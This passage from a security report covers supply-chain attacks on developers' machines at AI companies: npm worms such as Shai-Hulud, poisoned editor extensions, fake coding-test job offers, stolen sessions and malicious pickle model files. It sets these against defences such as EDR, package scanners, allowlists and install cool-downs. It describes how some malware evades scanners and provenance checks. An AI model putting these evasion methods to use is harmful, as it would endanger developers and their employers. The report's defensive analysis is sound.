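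The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Operating systems use these to check that a program comes from its stated developer, so a thief with a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12. Until then, it relied on blocks that prevented new Mac software from being approved under the old certificate, because revoking the certificate immediately might have stopped people from opening genuine apps.

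The finding about intellectual property is plausible, since the malware automatically searched for credentials and had no obvious use for research code. But the finding comes from OpenAI itself and dates from May 13. Grafana Labs missed one credential after the same attack, but OpenAI replaced every credential in the affected repositories, so a similar problem is less likely.

According to OpenAI, the two devices lacked new settings that block packages that are too recent, which would have stopped the infected one. The company had begun installing these settings on its machines after an earlier attack on Axios, another popular JavaScript library, but had not yet reached these two.

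### What a valid attestation proves

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of a package's origin. The malware published the packages from inside TanStack's real release pipeline while the pipeline was running on the main branch, so the signing system correctly recorded the pipeline, repository and branch.

A valid attestation therefore does not prove that anyone reviewed the code, or that the pipeline ran only code from the repository. It still helps against an attacker who steals an npm key and publishes from another computer. The attacker usually can't produce a record naming the project's pipeline, so a package that is suddenly missing its usual attestation is suspicious.

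Unit 42 and TanStack disagree about how TanStack could have prevented the misuse. Unit 42 blames a setting that made npm trust the whole repository instead of only one pipeline on a protected branch. But TanStack describes the trust as tied to the release pipeline on the main branch, which is where the malware ran. If that is correct, the narrower setting would not have stopped it. TanStack suggests either a manual review of each publication or a check on which step of the pipeline published the package. The check would have caught this attack, because the official publishing step never ran.

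Other attackers soon obtained valid attestations too. On June 1, 2026, someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add unreviewed code to the company's repositories, and got the company's own pipelines to publish at least 32 infected packages. In the sample Unit 42 analysed, one file had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, which a simple comparison with the previous release would have revealed. Socket, which scans packages for malware, reported in *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generating tool on August 28, all with valid provenance.

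### The Shai-Hulud family

The TanStack malware belongs to a family named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. The original worm appeared in September 2025 and infected more than 500 packages, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA. According to the internet-services company Akamai, the worm stole a key for publishing on npm, listed every package the key could change, and republished each one with a copy of itself inside. Each new victim with a publishing key gave it more packages to infect.

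A faster version followed that November. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 affected packages on November 25, and Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) reported at least 700. The worm also created tens of thousands of GitHub repositories, at times about 1,000 every half hour, and filled them with stolen data that other criminals could use. Merav Bar, a researcher at the cloud-security company Wiz, told CyberScoop that she expected "a long tail of exploitation" by both the original attackers and opportunists. According to Akamai, the November version and another in December could also wipe data.

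A group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the 2026 version, Mini Shai-Hulud. Researchers also link the group to the compromise of LiteLLM that March. On May 12, the day after the TanStack attack, someone published the worm's complete source code. Because others can now reuse it, shared code no longer indicates a shared author, and "family" here refers to related software rather than to one group.

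| Date | Infected npm packages | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 500 | Spread by itself with stolen publishing keys |
| November 2025 | At least 700 | Put stolen data in public repositories |
| April 22, 2026 | 1 | Passed itself off as Bitwarden's password tool for about 90 minutes |
| April 29, 2026 | 4 | Targeted developers who use SAP's business software |
| May 11, 2026 | 169 | Began at TanStack without a stolen credential |
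| May 19, 2026 | 323 | Published 639 versions in about an hour from one maintainer's account |
| June 1, 2026 | At least 32 | Used Red Hat's own pipelines |
| Early August 2026 | 444, or over 1,300 | Began with a package that has 154 million weekly downloads |
| August 28, 2026 | 1 | Ten versions, all with valid attestations |
| Early September 2026 | Up to 4 | Reused a known worm |
| October 2026 | 1 | Targeted developers of AI applications |

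The counts from April 22 to June 1 come from Unit 42. For the August attack, known as ChainDrop, the Russian-language report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) cites the security company StepSecurity's count of 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, also puts the number of packages just above 400. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites another security company, Aikido, for a figure of over 1,300, but this might be an early count of releases rather than packages.

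These numbers don't measure how many developers the worm reached. One infected package with 154 million weekly downloads can do more harm than hundreds that hardly anyone installs. The four packages in April mattered because companies that use SAP's tools often have valuable cloud accounts.

The September case concerns a weakness on npm's side. Aikido found a worm that researchers had already documented in four new package releases, after a gap of 111 days, and npm's malware scanning had let it through, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

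The latest known case is a package from Tensorlake, a company that provides cloud services and isolated test environments. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that malicious files entered the project's main branch under a maintainer's name on October 7, and that the release pipeline published them a day later. Someone checking the branch in between could have stopped the release. The malware stole data from browsers and files, including the settings of several AI coding tools. It also generated attestations for the packages it went on to infect.

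Deleting the infected package may not remove the worm. The Tensorlake version wrote settings files into repositories it could reach, so it would run again when a colleague opened the project in the editor VS Code or in Claude Code. Responders at the security company Sygnia have also seen companies internally use the infected packages they had published. When such a company rebuilt a machine and reinstalled its own software, it could infect the machine again. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that Sygnia advises rebuilding the pipeline from trusted sources as well as deleting the package.

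### Editor extensions

Developers customise their code editors with extensions, small programs that check spelling, change colours or connect an AI assistant. An extension can generally read any file its user can, and many editors update extensions automatically. The theft of GitHub's 3,800 repositories in May 2026 began with an extension.

GlassWorm, which the security company Koi disclosed in October 2025, is the best-known attack through code editor extensions. Koi first found it in seven extensions on Open VSX, a public store that serves several alternatives to Microsoft's VS Code. The attackers had written part of the code in characters that editors do not display, so a reviewer would see blank space. The malware stole npm and GitHub credentials and could use them to compromise more extensions. Koi called it a self-spreading worm and reported 35,800 installs. The operators of Open VSX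 said that it did not spread by itself in the usual sense and that bots had inflated the install count.

The campaign, or people who copied it, remained active a year later. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) describes two malicious colour themes linked to GlassWorm. They appeared in Microsoft's store and Open VSX and had thousands of installs. A theme only needs a list of colours, so any program inside one is a warning sign.

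Attackers also imitate extensions that developers already trust. In August 2026, researchers found 77 counterfeits on Open VSX that all contacted the same domain. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 19 of them collected details about the victim's repositories and build systems. An attacker can use such details to work out which company a developer works for and whether the laptop is worth investigating further.

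In late October, a malicious version of the Claude Code extension, 2.1.313, appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, an editor for programming with AI. It collected details about the machine and tried to open a tunnel through which the attacker could connect to it, according to *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). It also installed the attacker's login key and a program to maintain access, according to *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (Socket, 2026) confirms that Cursor removed the version. A clean version, 2.1.314, replaced it. Updating would not necessarily have removed the login key, so anyone who had installed the malicious version also needed to check the machine.

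### Job offers and coding tests

North Korean operatives pose as employers as well as job applicants. In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported that one group contacted cryptocurrency developers on LinkedIn, sent them a job description and then set a coding test. Candidates had to run and improve a working project, such as a program that displays cryptocurrency prices.

The project fetched data from several genuine websites and from one that the attackers controlled. The attackers' server sent malicious data only to targets, whom it identified partly by internet address and location, and ordinary data to most other visitors. A candidate who read the project's code carefully would have found little that looked suspicious, and a security researcher who ran it later would probably have seen nothing malicious happen. On a target's Mac, the malware collected saved passwords, login keys and cloud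 settings.

Fake job interviews work well on employed developers. They expect to run unfamiliar code in an interview, they want to finish quickly, and they have a good reason not to mention it to their employer's security team. If they use a work laptop, the attackers get the employer's credentials.

The FBI blames the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The attackers reached Bybit through the laptop of a developer at Safe, which made the software Bybit used to approve transfers. The laptop had run a project that posed as a stock-investment simulator. The attackers took session tokens for Safe's cloud account from it, and later changed the web page on which Bybit's staff approved a transfer.

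### Stolen sessions

A session token is a piece of data that a website gives a browser after a login so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. Anyone who has a copy of the token is logged in too. The attackers at Safe did not need the developer's second proof of identity because the developer had already supplied it when logging in.

An attacker can also get a session without putting malware on the laptop. The attacker sends the victim a link to a fake login page that passes everything on to the real site. When the victim enters a password and a one-time code, the real site accepts both, and the attacker's server keeps the session. On September 8, 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained several npm packages, responded to an email from a fake npm support address that told him to renew his two-factor login. The attacker took over his account and published malicious versions of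 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week.

Phishing of this kind takes over an account, not the machine, but for an AI researcher the difference may be small. Many researchers run experiments in notebooks, which are web pages that execute code on the cluster, so an attacker who steals a session for the notebook server can run code there too. Companies have to revoke open sessions as well as change the password, as OpenAI did for its two employees.

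### Model files that run code

AI researchers also regularly download trained models from strangers. Many of these models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. These instructions can run any command, so loading a model can be as risky as running a program. The intern at ByteDance allegedly used such files against his colleagues, but a stranger can do the same by publishing a model that people want to try.

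In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public store of AI models. Each contained a short program that connected to an outside server and let whoever ran that server control the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner had missed both because their author had compressed them in an unusual way. The files were also broken, so loading them ended in an error, but Python runs a file's instructions in order and had already run the malicious ones. A researcher would probably have assumed the download was faulty and tried another model. ReversingLabs thought the two files looked more like a test of the method than a real attack, and Hugging Face removed them within a day of the company's report.

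A researcher is likely to load a large model on a machine with powerful processors, often one in the training cluster. Malicious code in a model file can therefore start running closer to the weights and training data than code from an infected package on a laptop.

Newer formats avoid the problem by storing only numbers and their labels. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, is the most common. Since January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has also loaded only weights and a few simple kinds of data by default. That April, its developers disclosed that in older versions a specially made file could run code even with this restriction on. Older research files often contain other kinds of objects, and researchers who need them have to list each kind as safe or turn the restriction off.

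## What do virus scanning and device hardening stop?

An infected package, a malicious editor extension or a malicious model file runs with the developer's own permissions. Companies defend against them with detection software, which tries to recognise malicious code, and with hardening, which changes the machine's settings so that such code cannot start or cannot do much. Hardening is more dependable against code that nobody has seen before.

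### How detection works

The oldest method is signature matching. When a security company obtains a piece of malware, it records a signature, which is either a hash of the file or a sequence of bytes that legitimate programs don't contain, and sends it to its customers' machines. The scanner on each machine compares new files with these signatures. This is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, and there is plenty of known malware to look for. The security blog msuiche counted about 226,000 records of malicious packages in public advisories for npm and Python in May 2026.

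Scanners can't have a signature for a malicious package before somebody finds it. The infected TanStack packages were on npm for half an hour before an outside researcher reported them. A developer who installed one in that time could have had a fully updated scanner and still had no signature that matched it. Heuristics look for suspicious traits instead, such as scrambled text or a script that downloads a program and runs it. They can catch new malware, but they also raise more false alarms.

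Endpoint detection and response (EDR) uses a component in the operating system to log each program that starts, which program started it, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. It then applies rules to detect suspicious chains of events. For example, if a word processor starts a command line that downloads and runs another program, EDR can stop the program, cut the laptop off from the network and alert an analyst.

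On an accountant's laptop, that chain is almost always an attack, but on a developer's laptop similar chains run all day. The package manager starts Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser), which starts a command line, which downloads and runs a component. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between capability and intent. The same function call can start a build script or give an attacker remote control, and nothing in the call shows which. msuiche notes that EDR does not flag Node.js for reading hidden settings files, because Node.js normally reads them. Network monitoring ignores a message to the chat service Discord because that is normal too.

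Stealing tokens takes seconds, so an alert may well arrive after the theft. The record is still useful because it can show which machines ran the malware and which files it read, and therefore which secrets the company has to replace.

### How EDR products perform

Commercial products do fairly well in independent tests. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) ran 50 attacks against each of 12 products. Each attack had three phases: taking over a first computer, spreading through the network, and reaching the valuable data. The products automatically blocked between 74 and 100 percent of attacks in the first phase, with an average of about 90 percent, and all of them had blocked every attack by the end of the third phase.

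The first-phase figure matters most for developers, because the tokens that package malware steals are on the first machine it infects. In the test's example scenario, the attacker starts with a phishing email and has to cross several Windows computers to reach a server with credit-card data, which gives the software several chances to stop the attack. AV-Comparatives treats a late block as a partial failure. If a product stops an attack only in the third phase, 75 percent of the cost of a full breach counts against it. Vendors also choose whether to take part, and the two that missed certification remained anonymous.

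The nonprofit MITRE (2025) tested security products against imitations of a criminal group and a Chinese espionage group. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that only 11 vendors took part, down from 19 a year earlier, and that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne were among those missing. In a test that contained only harmless activity, three of the 11 products blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, in which the attacker changed settings for the company's login system, because it was too hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration. An automatic rule on a busy developer's laptop is unlikely to make that distinction better than the specialists who designed the attack.

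False alarms were worse in MITRE's 2024 round, when some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, as CyberScoop reported. Testers now pay more attention to them. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) includes harmless administrative work alongside a 14-stage attack. It also distinguishes alerts, which an analyst sees at once, from records the analyst has to search for. Nine products earned certification.

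Attackers who can adapt do much better. In *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025), 52 people in 12 teams, including professional penetration testers, tried to break into a realistic company network and lost points whenever a detection tool raised an alert. Eleven of the 32 techniques they used evaded every tool. More than 90 percent of the alerts from the open-source tools were false, while the commercial tools raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The contest was harder on the tools than most real attacks, because teams saw alerts almost immediately and could try again, and because the organisers switched off automatic blocking. It is still a reasonable model of a patient attacker who has a copy of the victim's security software and can practise on it.

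Researchers have also built experimental detectors that turn EDR records into a graph of which program started or touched what, and look for unusual patterns. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of these systems, ran several of them on one EDR dataset. In that test, one detector produced 40 correct detections and about 90,000 false ones. Detectors that raised fewer alerts found one malicious item or none.

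Security teams usually respond to false alarms by writing exceptions, such as one that ignores everything Node.js does in a project folder. Each exception also hides any attack that fits it. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

### How package scanners perform

A company can also scan packages before developers install them. Guo and colleagues compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 harmless ones. The results depended mainly on how much evidence of bad intent each tool required.

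| Tool | Method | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (static mode) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 86% |
| GuardDog | Traces data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | About 2.5% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GENIE | Requires several kinds of data flowing to one destination | 46.1% | About 0.1% |

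Even the best result would mean mostly false alarms at a real company, where malicious packages are rare. If developers brought in 5,000 new package versions a month and one was malicious, IntelGuard would have a 94 percent chance of catching it but would also raise about 74 false alarms. That estimate of false alarms may be too high, because the harmless packages in the study were popular ones, which tend to trigger more of them.

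Some tools also become less effective with age. One machine-learning detector found 87 percent of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39 percent of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that attackers had switched to short, simple code that looked like everyone else's, rather than becoming more sophisticated. Four-fifths of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that existing detectors of malicious Python packages have a false-positive rate of 15 to 30 percent, which can mean more than 4,000 false alerts a week. It also reports that organisations respond by switching the tools off or loosening their settings.

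Newer detectors have done better in live use. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) screened 91,949 Python packages over 37 days with a detector tuned to flag one harmless package in a thousand. It found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day on average. *MalGuard* (2025) screened 64,348 new packages and flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the others were users' test demos, and six were pranks. A small team could check this many alerts. But the researchers reviewed only flagged packages, so these trials don't show how many malicious packages the detectors missed.

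### Scanning model files

Pickle files, a Python format, can run commands when they are loaded. Scanners mostly check them for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but Python and its libraries offer so many ways to do the same thing that no such list is complete. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrated this with malicious test files that leading scanners passed as safe. A scanner can instead load the file in isolation and observe what it does, but this takes more computing power and catches only behaviour that the scanner classifies as malicious.

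*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested new attacks on ten scanners and four websites that host models. The most successful attack evaded the scanners 63 percent of the time. It also got past PyTorch's default restricted loading, which relies on a list of approved functions. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a stranger's pickle file is safe. Companies are better off requiring a format that stores only numbers, and opening older files on an isolated machine without secrets or access to the cluster.

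### Managed devices and administrator rights

To harden its machines, a company first needs to know which ones it has. On a managed device, central software enforces settings such as screen locks and updates, and lets administrators wipe a lost laptop remotely. Management stops few attacks by itself, but the company needs it to apply all other settings and confirm that they stay in place. Management also lets servers refuse logins from unknown machines, which makes a stolen password less useful. According to Forrester, unmanaged devices were a blind spot for many products in MITRE's tests.

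Without standing administrator rights, developers work in an ordinary account and request extra rights for a particular task. Malware running under the ordinary account can't easily switch off EDR or hide deep in the operating system, but it can still read the developer's tokens, because those belong to the same account. Developers need administrator rights fairly often, for example to install drivers or debugging tools, and if approval takes hours they will ask for a permanent exemption. Approval within minutes, with a log of what each person did, removes most of the reason to ask for one.

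### Allowlists and install scripts

A virus scanner blocks programs it identifies as malicious, while allowlisting blocks every program the company hasn't approved. Allowlisting works well on machines that run a few fixed programs. On a developer's laptop, the list has to include Node.js and Python, which will run any script, so malware written in JavaScript can run through Node.js. Allowlisting does still block any separate, unapproved program that the malware downloads.

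Allowlists are more practical for browser and editor extensions, because a developer needs perhaps twenty extensions and can wait a day for a new one. The company should approve specific versions of both extensions and packages, since an update can make a safe one malicious. In a June 2026 attack that Microsoft (2026) analysed, the attacker first published a clean version of a package as bait and then a malicious one. Anyone who had reviewed the clean version and approved the package by name would have let in the malicious version too.

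Package managers can also refuse to run packages' installation scripts. Guo and colleagues found that 72 percent of the malicious npm packages used such scripts, and that 21 percent had no malicious JavaScript anywhere else. Only about 2 percent of all npm packages have installation scripts, so switching them off breaks relatively little. Some popular tools do need them, and a company has to list those as exceptions. A frustrated developer may turn all scripts back on. The setting only delays malware in a package's main code, which runs when the developer's program loads the package.

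### Sign-in, outbound traffic and disk encryption

Hardware-bound sign-in keeps a private key inside a security chip or USB device. The website sends a random number, the device signs it together with the site's address, and the site checks the signature. A fake login page has a different address, so the real site rejects any signature made there. This defeats the kind of phishing that took over Josh Junon's npm account. It does not protect session tokens, which malware can copy from the browser. Some services now also tie the session to the chip, so a copied token fails on the attacker's computer, but malware on the user's laptop can still use the session from there.

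A company can also limit where its machines send data. Protective DNS, the mildest version, refuses to look up the addresses of known malicious sites. A stricter rule allows only approved destinations. This would have stopped the TanStack malware from sending tokens through the messenger Session, which few developers need for work. But developers need GitHub, so the company would have to approve it, and the Shai-Hulud worm of November 2025 could still have put stolen data in GitHub repositories.

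Strict limits suit build machines better than laptops, because build machines contact few addresses and nobody browses the web on them. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) recommends separating permission to use the network from permission to read secrets. One build step could then download packages without access to secrets, and a later step could use the secrets without network access.

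Disk encryption protects the data on a lost laptop, particularly if the laptop is switched off. Encryption costs almost nothing and every company should use it, but it has no effect on malware that runs after the developer has logged in.

### Keeping code off the laptop

In a remote workspace, the laptop only displays the work. The code, tools and secrets stay on a server, so a stolen laptop contains little of value. The infected package runs on the server too. If the workspace is also disposable, the company deletes it after each task and creates the next one from a clean copy, so malware doesn't carry over. Microsoft recommends its own products for this, Dev Box and GitHub Codespaces. It also recommends a separate, locked-down workstation for administrators.

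The benefit depends on what the workspace can reach. If it holds the same broad GitHub token as the laptop did, an infected package can steal that token within seconds, and deleting the workspace an hour later doesn't help. A workspace limited to one project, with a token that can only read that project, exposes far less. Malware on the laptop can still capture the screen or type commands into an open remote session.

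Developers understandably complain that typing in remote workspaces can lag, that the tools they have customised over years may be missing, and that they can't work offline. Some will copy code to their laptops to avoid these problems. Blocking the clipboard makes copying harder, but it also stops people from pasting an error message into a search engine. AI researchers may mind remote workspaces less than most developers, because their experiments already run on remote processors.

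### RAND's endpoint measures

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues spread these measures over four levels. ISL1 also includes multifactor authentication, which it takes over from RAND's earlier framework for weights.

| Level | Main endpoint measures it adds | Effect on an infected package |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | EDR on machines that hold insights; intrusion detection; office macros switched off | May raise an alert, and leaves a record |
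| ISL2 | Managed devices; full-disk encryption; allowlisted browser extensions; protective DNS | Blocks contact with known malicious sites |
| ISL3 | Company devices only; temporary administrator rights; reviewed dependencies with fixed versions; separate environments for strangers' code; isolated browsers; clipboard limits; no USB storage | Keeps out most unreviewed versions, and keeps unknown code away from sensitive files |
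| ISL4 | Production systems cut off from the internet; a current inventory of software components; no cloud-based coding assistants; regular replacement of hardware | Leaves malware on production systems with no direct route out |

RAND's experts judged software supply-chain attacks feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, yet the study's main defences against infected packages start only at ISL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. A company that stops at ISL2 relies largely on EDR and lists of known malicious sites, which are weak against a new infected package. Locking package versions and reviewing packages costs far less than most other ISL3 measures, so a company has good reason to do both early.

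At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend periodically inspecting sensitive devices, sometimes by taking them apart to look for hidden radios or keyloggers. Inspection is one of the few measures that could find tampered hardware, which no scanner running on the device can reliably detect.

### Cool-down periods

A cool-down period is a rule that nobody may install a package version until it reaches a set age, often seven days. The rule works without anyone judging the code, because somebody usually discovers a malicious version quickly and the package store removes it.

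Suppose a malicious version is available for 40 minutes, and 200 machines each install the latest version once that day, at a random time. A day has 1,440 minutes, so each machine has a 40/1,440, or 1 in 36, chance of installing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (35/36)^200 = 0.996, or 99.6 percent.

On average, between five and six machines would install the version. With a seven-day cool-down on every machine, none would, because the version disappears long before the cool-down ends.

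The calculation assumes that every machine uses the package and installs the newest version, and that installation times are independent and spread evenly over 24 hours. Real companies differ from this. If all the installations fall within an eight-hour working day, about 17 machines install the malicious version when the attack happens during those hours, and perhaps none do when it happens at night. Many projects also fix their package versions in a file, so far fewer machines fetch new ones.

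Even a few machines without the cool-down leave a substantial risk. If 190 of the 200 machines have it, there is still a 25 percent chance that at least one of the other ten will be infected. The two laptops that the TanStack malware reached at OpenAI did not have the cool-down.

Most of the recent package attacks were short. The malicious version of LiteLLM in October 2026 was available for an hour and 43 minutes. According to Datadog Security Labs, waiting a day before installing new releases would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios in March. The 2025 attack on the build tool Nx lasted four to five hours, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*. Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. A 14-day wait would have blocked nine of the ten.

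A broader and less encouraging survey, daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, examined 21 well-known incidents since 2018 and concluded that a seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11. The wait would not have stopped the attack on the network-management company SolarWinds, which lasted about nine months, or the malicious code in the npm package event-stream, which lasted about two. If a malicious version stays undetected for two months, a week-long cool-down only delays the first infection. Both samples are small and informal, and they include only attacks that someone eventually found, so they probably overstate the share that a cool-down would stop.

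If everyone waits a week, there may be nobody left to discover the attack, and insanitybit argues that Woodruff's figures might not hold in that case. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that those who wait benefit from others who get infected first. But security companies scan new packages as they appear, without needing victims. An outside researcher, for example, reported the October LiteLLM release 26 minutes after publication. Attackers can adapt to a week's wait with malware that stays dormant for eight days and looks harmless until then. The objection is stronger for such malware, because its first victims may be the first to notice it, but a longer wait also gives the real maintainer more time to notice a release they did not make.

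Paterson proposes that package stores hold every release in a public queue for a few days before distributing it, so that scanners and maintainers could inspect it before anyone installs it. This seems better in the long run, but companies can't introduce it on their own.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a waiting period delays urgent fixes and that developers will learn to get around it. Sonatype sells competing tools, but its first point is sound, so a company needs a quick way to exempt security patches. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026), from another security vendor, argues that a one-week wait causes very little friction because developers rarely need a version less than a week old.

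The main package managers now support cool-downs. pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm, added them in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. Willison (2026) lists similar settings for several others, including Python's pip, which at first accepted only a fixed date instead of a number of days. npm counts the wait in days and pnpm counts it in minutes, so a developer who enters 7 in pnpm, meaning seven days, gets seven minutes. Nesbitt adds that some tools apply the wait only to packages a project names directly, not to those packages' own dependencies.

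Adoption is still low. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates. Only 135 had adopted its cool-down by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays they set, 64 percent were seven days. The study excluded one other project whose cool-down delayed nothing because the project had misnamed the setting.

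### Where each measure interrupts an attack

A package attack usually has five steps. Microsoft (2026) describes the first four in a campaign of packages that imitated companies' internal ones. The victim installed a package, and a script ran automatically. The script fetched a second program, which collected credentials and details about the machine and sent them out. In the fifth step, the attacker reuses the stolen credentials elsewhere. Few measures interrupt more than one or two of these steps, so a company needs several. The cheapest effective combination is probably a cool-down, disabled install scripts and tokens with narrow permissions, with EDR to show what happened if they fail.

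| Measure | Step it interrupts | What gets past it | Cost to developers and likely workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature scanning | Install, run | New malware | Slower builds; excluding project folders from scans |
| EDR | Run, collect, send | Activity that resembles ordinary development | False alarms; broad exceptions |
| Managed devices | Reuse, if servers refuse unknown machines | Anything that runs on the managed laptop | Less privacy and control; working on a personal laptop |
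| No standing administrator rights | Run, in part | Theft of the developer's own files and tokens | Waiting for approval; permanent exemptions |
| Program allowlisting | Run | Scripts that run in Node.js or Python | Delays for new tools; rewriting them as scripts |
| Approved packages with fixed versions | Install | Malware that reviewers miss | Slow reviews; pasting the code in by hand |
| Disabled install scripts | Run | Malware in the package's main code | Some packages break; turning all scripts back on |
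| Cool-down | Install | Attacks that outlast the wait | Later fixes; long lists of exempt packages |
| Hardware-bound sign-in | Reuse of passwords, and of sessions tied to the chip | Ordinary session tokens and access keys | Lost devices; long-lived tokens for scripts |
| Outbound traffic limits | Send, and run if the malware downloads a second program | Transfers through approved sites such as GitHub | Broken tools; using a phone's connection |
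| Disk encryption | None | All package malware | Almost none |
| Disposable workspaces | Collect, by limiting which secrets are present | Theft of the secrets in that workspace | Lag and missing tools; copying code to the laptop |

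## How are software flaws on developers' machines found and fixed in time?

Attackers can also break into a developer's machine through an accidental flaw in legitimate software. The usual remedy is to install a newer version quickly, but a cool-down period, which protects against malicious packages, delays that update.

### From a published flaw to a fixed machine

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed the flaw in its restricted loading mode as CVE-2025-32434. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public serial number that vendors, security staff and scanning tools all use to identify the same flaw.

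To fix the flaw, a company first needs an inventory of the machines that have PyTorch and the versions on them. A scanner matches the inventory against the published record, which lists every version up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable. Security staff rank the flaw against everything else the scanner found, since there is usually more than they can fix that week. Someone then tests that the training code still runs with version 2.6 and installs that version. Finally, someone checks that the fix took effect. A notebook that was open during the update keeps using the old version until its owner restarts it, even though the scanner now finds the new one on the disk.

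PyTorch had fixed the flaw in version 2.6, released in January, so companies that update routinely were protected before they knew of it. No attacks using the flaw were publicly reported in the months after its disclosure.

Finding and fixing flaws depends on having a software inventory, because nobody can patch a program they don't know they have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for a current inventory of software components only at ISL4, which seems late.

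Matching has become less reliable too. Many scanners rely on the National Vulnerability Database, where the American standards institute NIST used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would do this only for flaws that meet certain criteria. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth of NIST on the growing number of reports: "our ability to keep up is just not there". Flaws that don't meet the criteria stay in the database as "Not Scheduled", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A scanner that needs the product list may therefore miss a flaw that has had a CVE number for weeks. For Python and JavaScript libraries, databases organised by package name, such as GitHub's, work better.

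### What ordinary scanners miss

Ordinary scanners start from the operating system's list of installed programs, and much AI software never appears there. Each Python project usually has its own environment, a folder with its own copies of libraries, and a researcher's laptop may hold dozens of them from finished experiments. A notebook can install another library mid-experiment without recording it in any project file. Python packages also contain compiled libraries. When a dangerous flaw in the image library libwebp became public in September 2023, updating the operating system's copy did not fix the copy inside Pillow, a popular Python package for handling images.

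A container packages a program with the other software it needs and keeps the versions it was built with. A team that scans a container once and then runs it for six months will miss every flaw published after the scan. Scanning the container also misses software outside it, such as the driver for the machine's graphics processors (GPUs) and Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to those GPUs. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that a malicious container could use to take over the whole machine with three lines of configuration. Teams tend to put off updating the toolkit and the driver, because a new driver has to work with the installed AI libraries and the update usually interrupts running jobs.

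OX Security reported in October 2025 that two AI code editors, Cursor and Windsurf, contained an old copy of the browser engine Chromium with at least 94 published flaws. An inventory that lists only "Cursor" doesn't show that the editor contains Chromium. Editor extensions are installed in the user's own folder, and many flaws in them never receive a CVE number.

A researcher can start an experiment-tracking server, which records the settings and results of each training run, with a single command on a workstation, then forget about it and leave it running long after its last use. A company will find these servers more reliably by scanning its network for open services than by listing installed programs. It can cover most of the other gaps by searching home folders for Python environments and extensions, and by rescanning stored containers whenever new flaws appear.

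### Severity and likelihood

Security staff mostly rank flaws with two scores and a list. One score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw's potential severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to click something, and how much the attacker could then read, change or interrupt. A formula turns the answers into a score, and 9 or more counts as critical.

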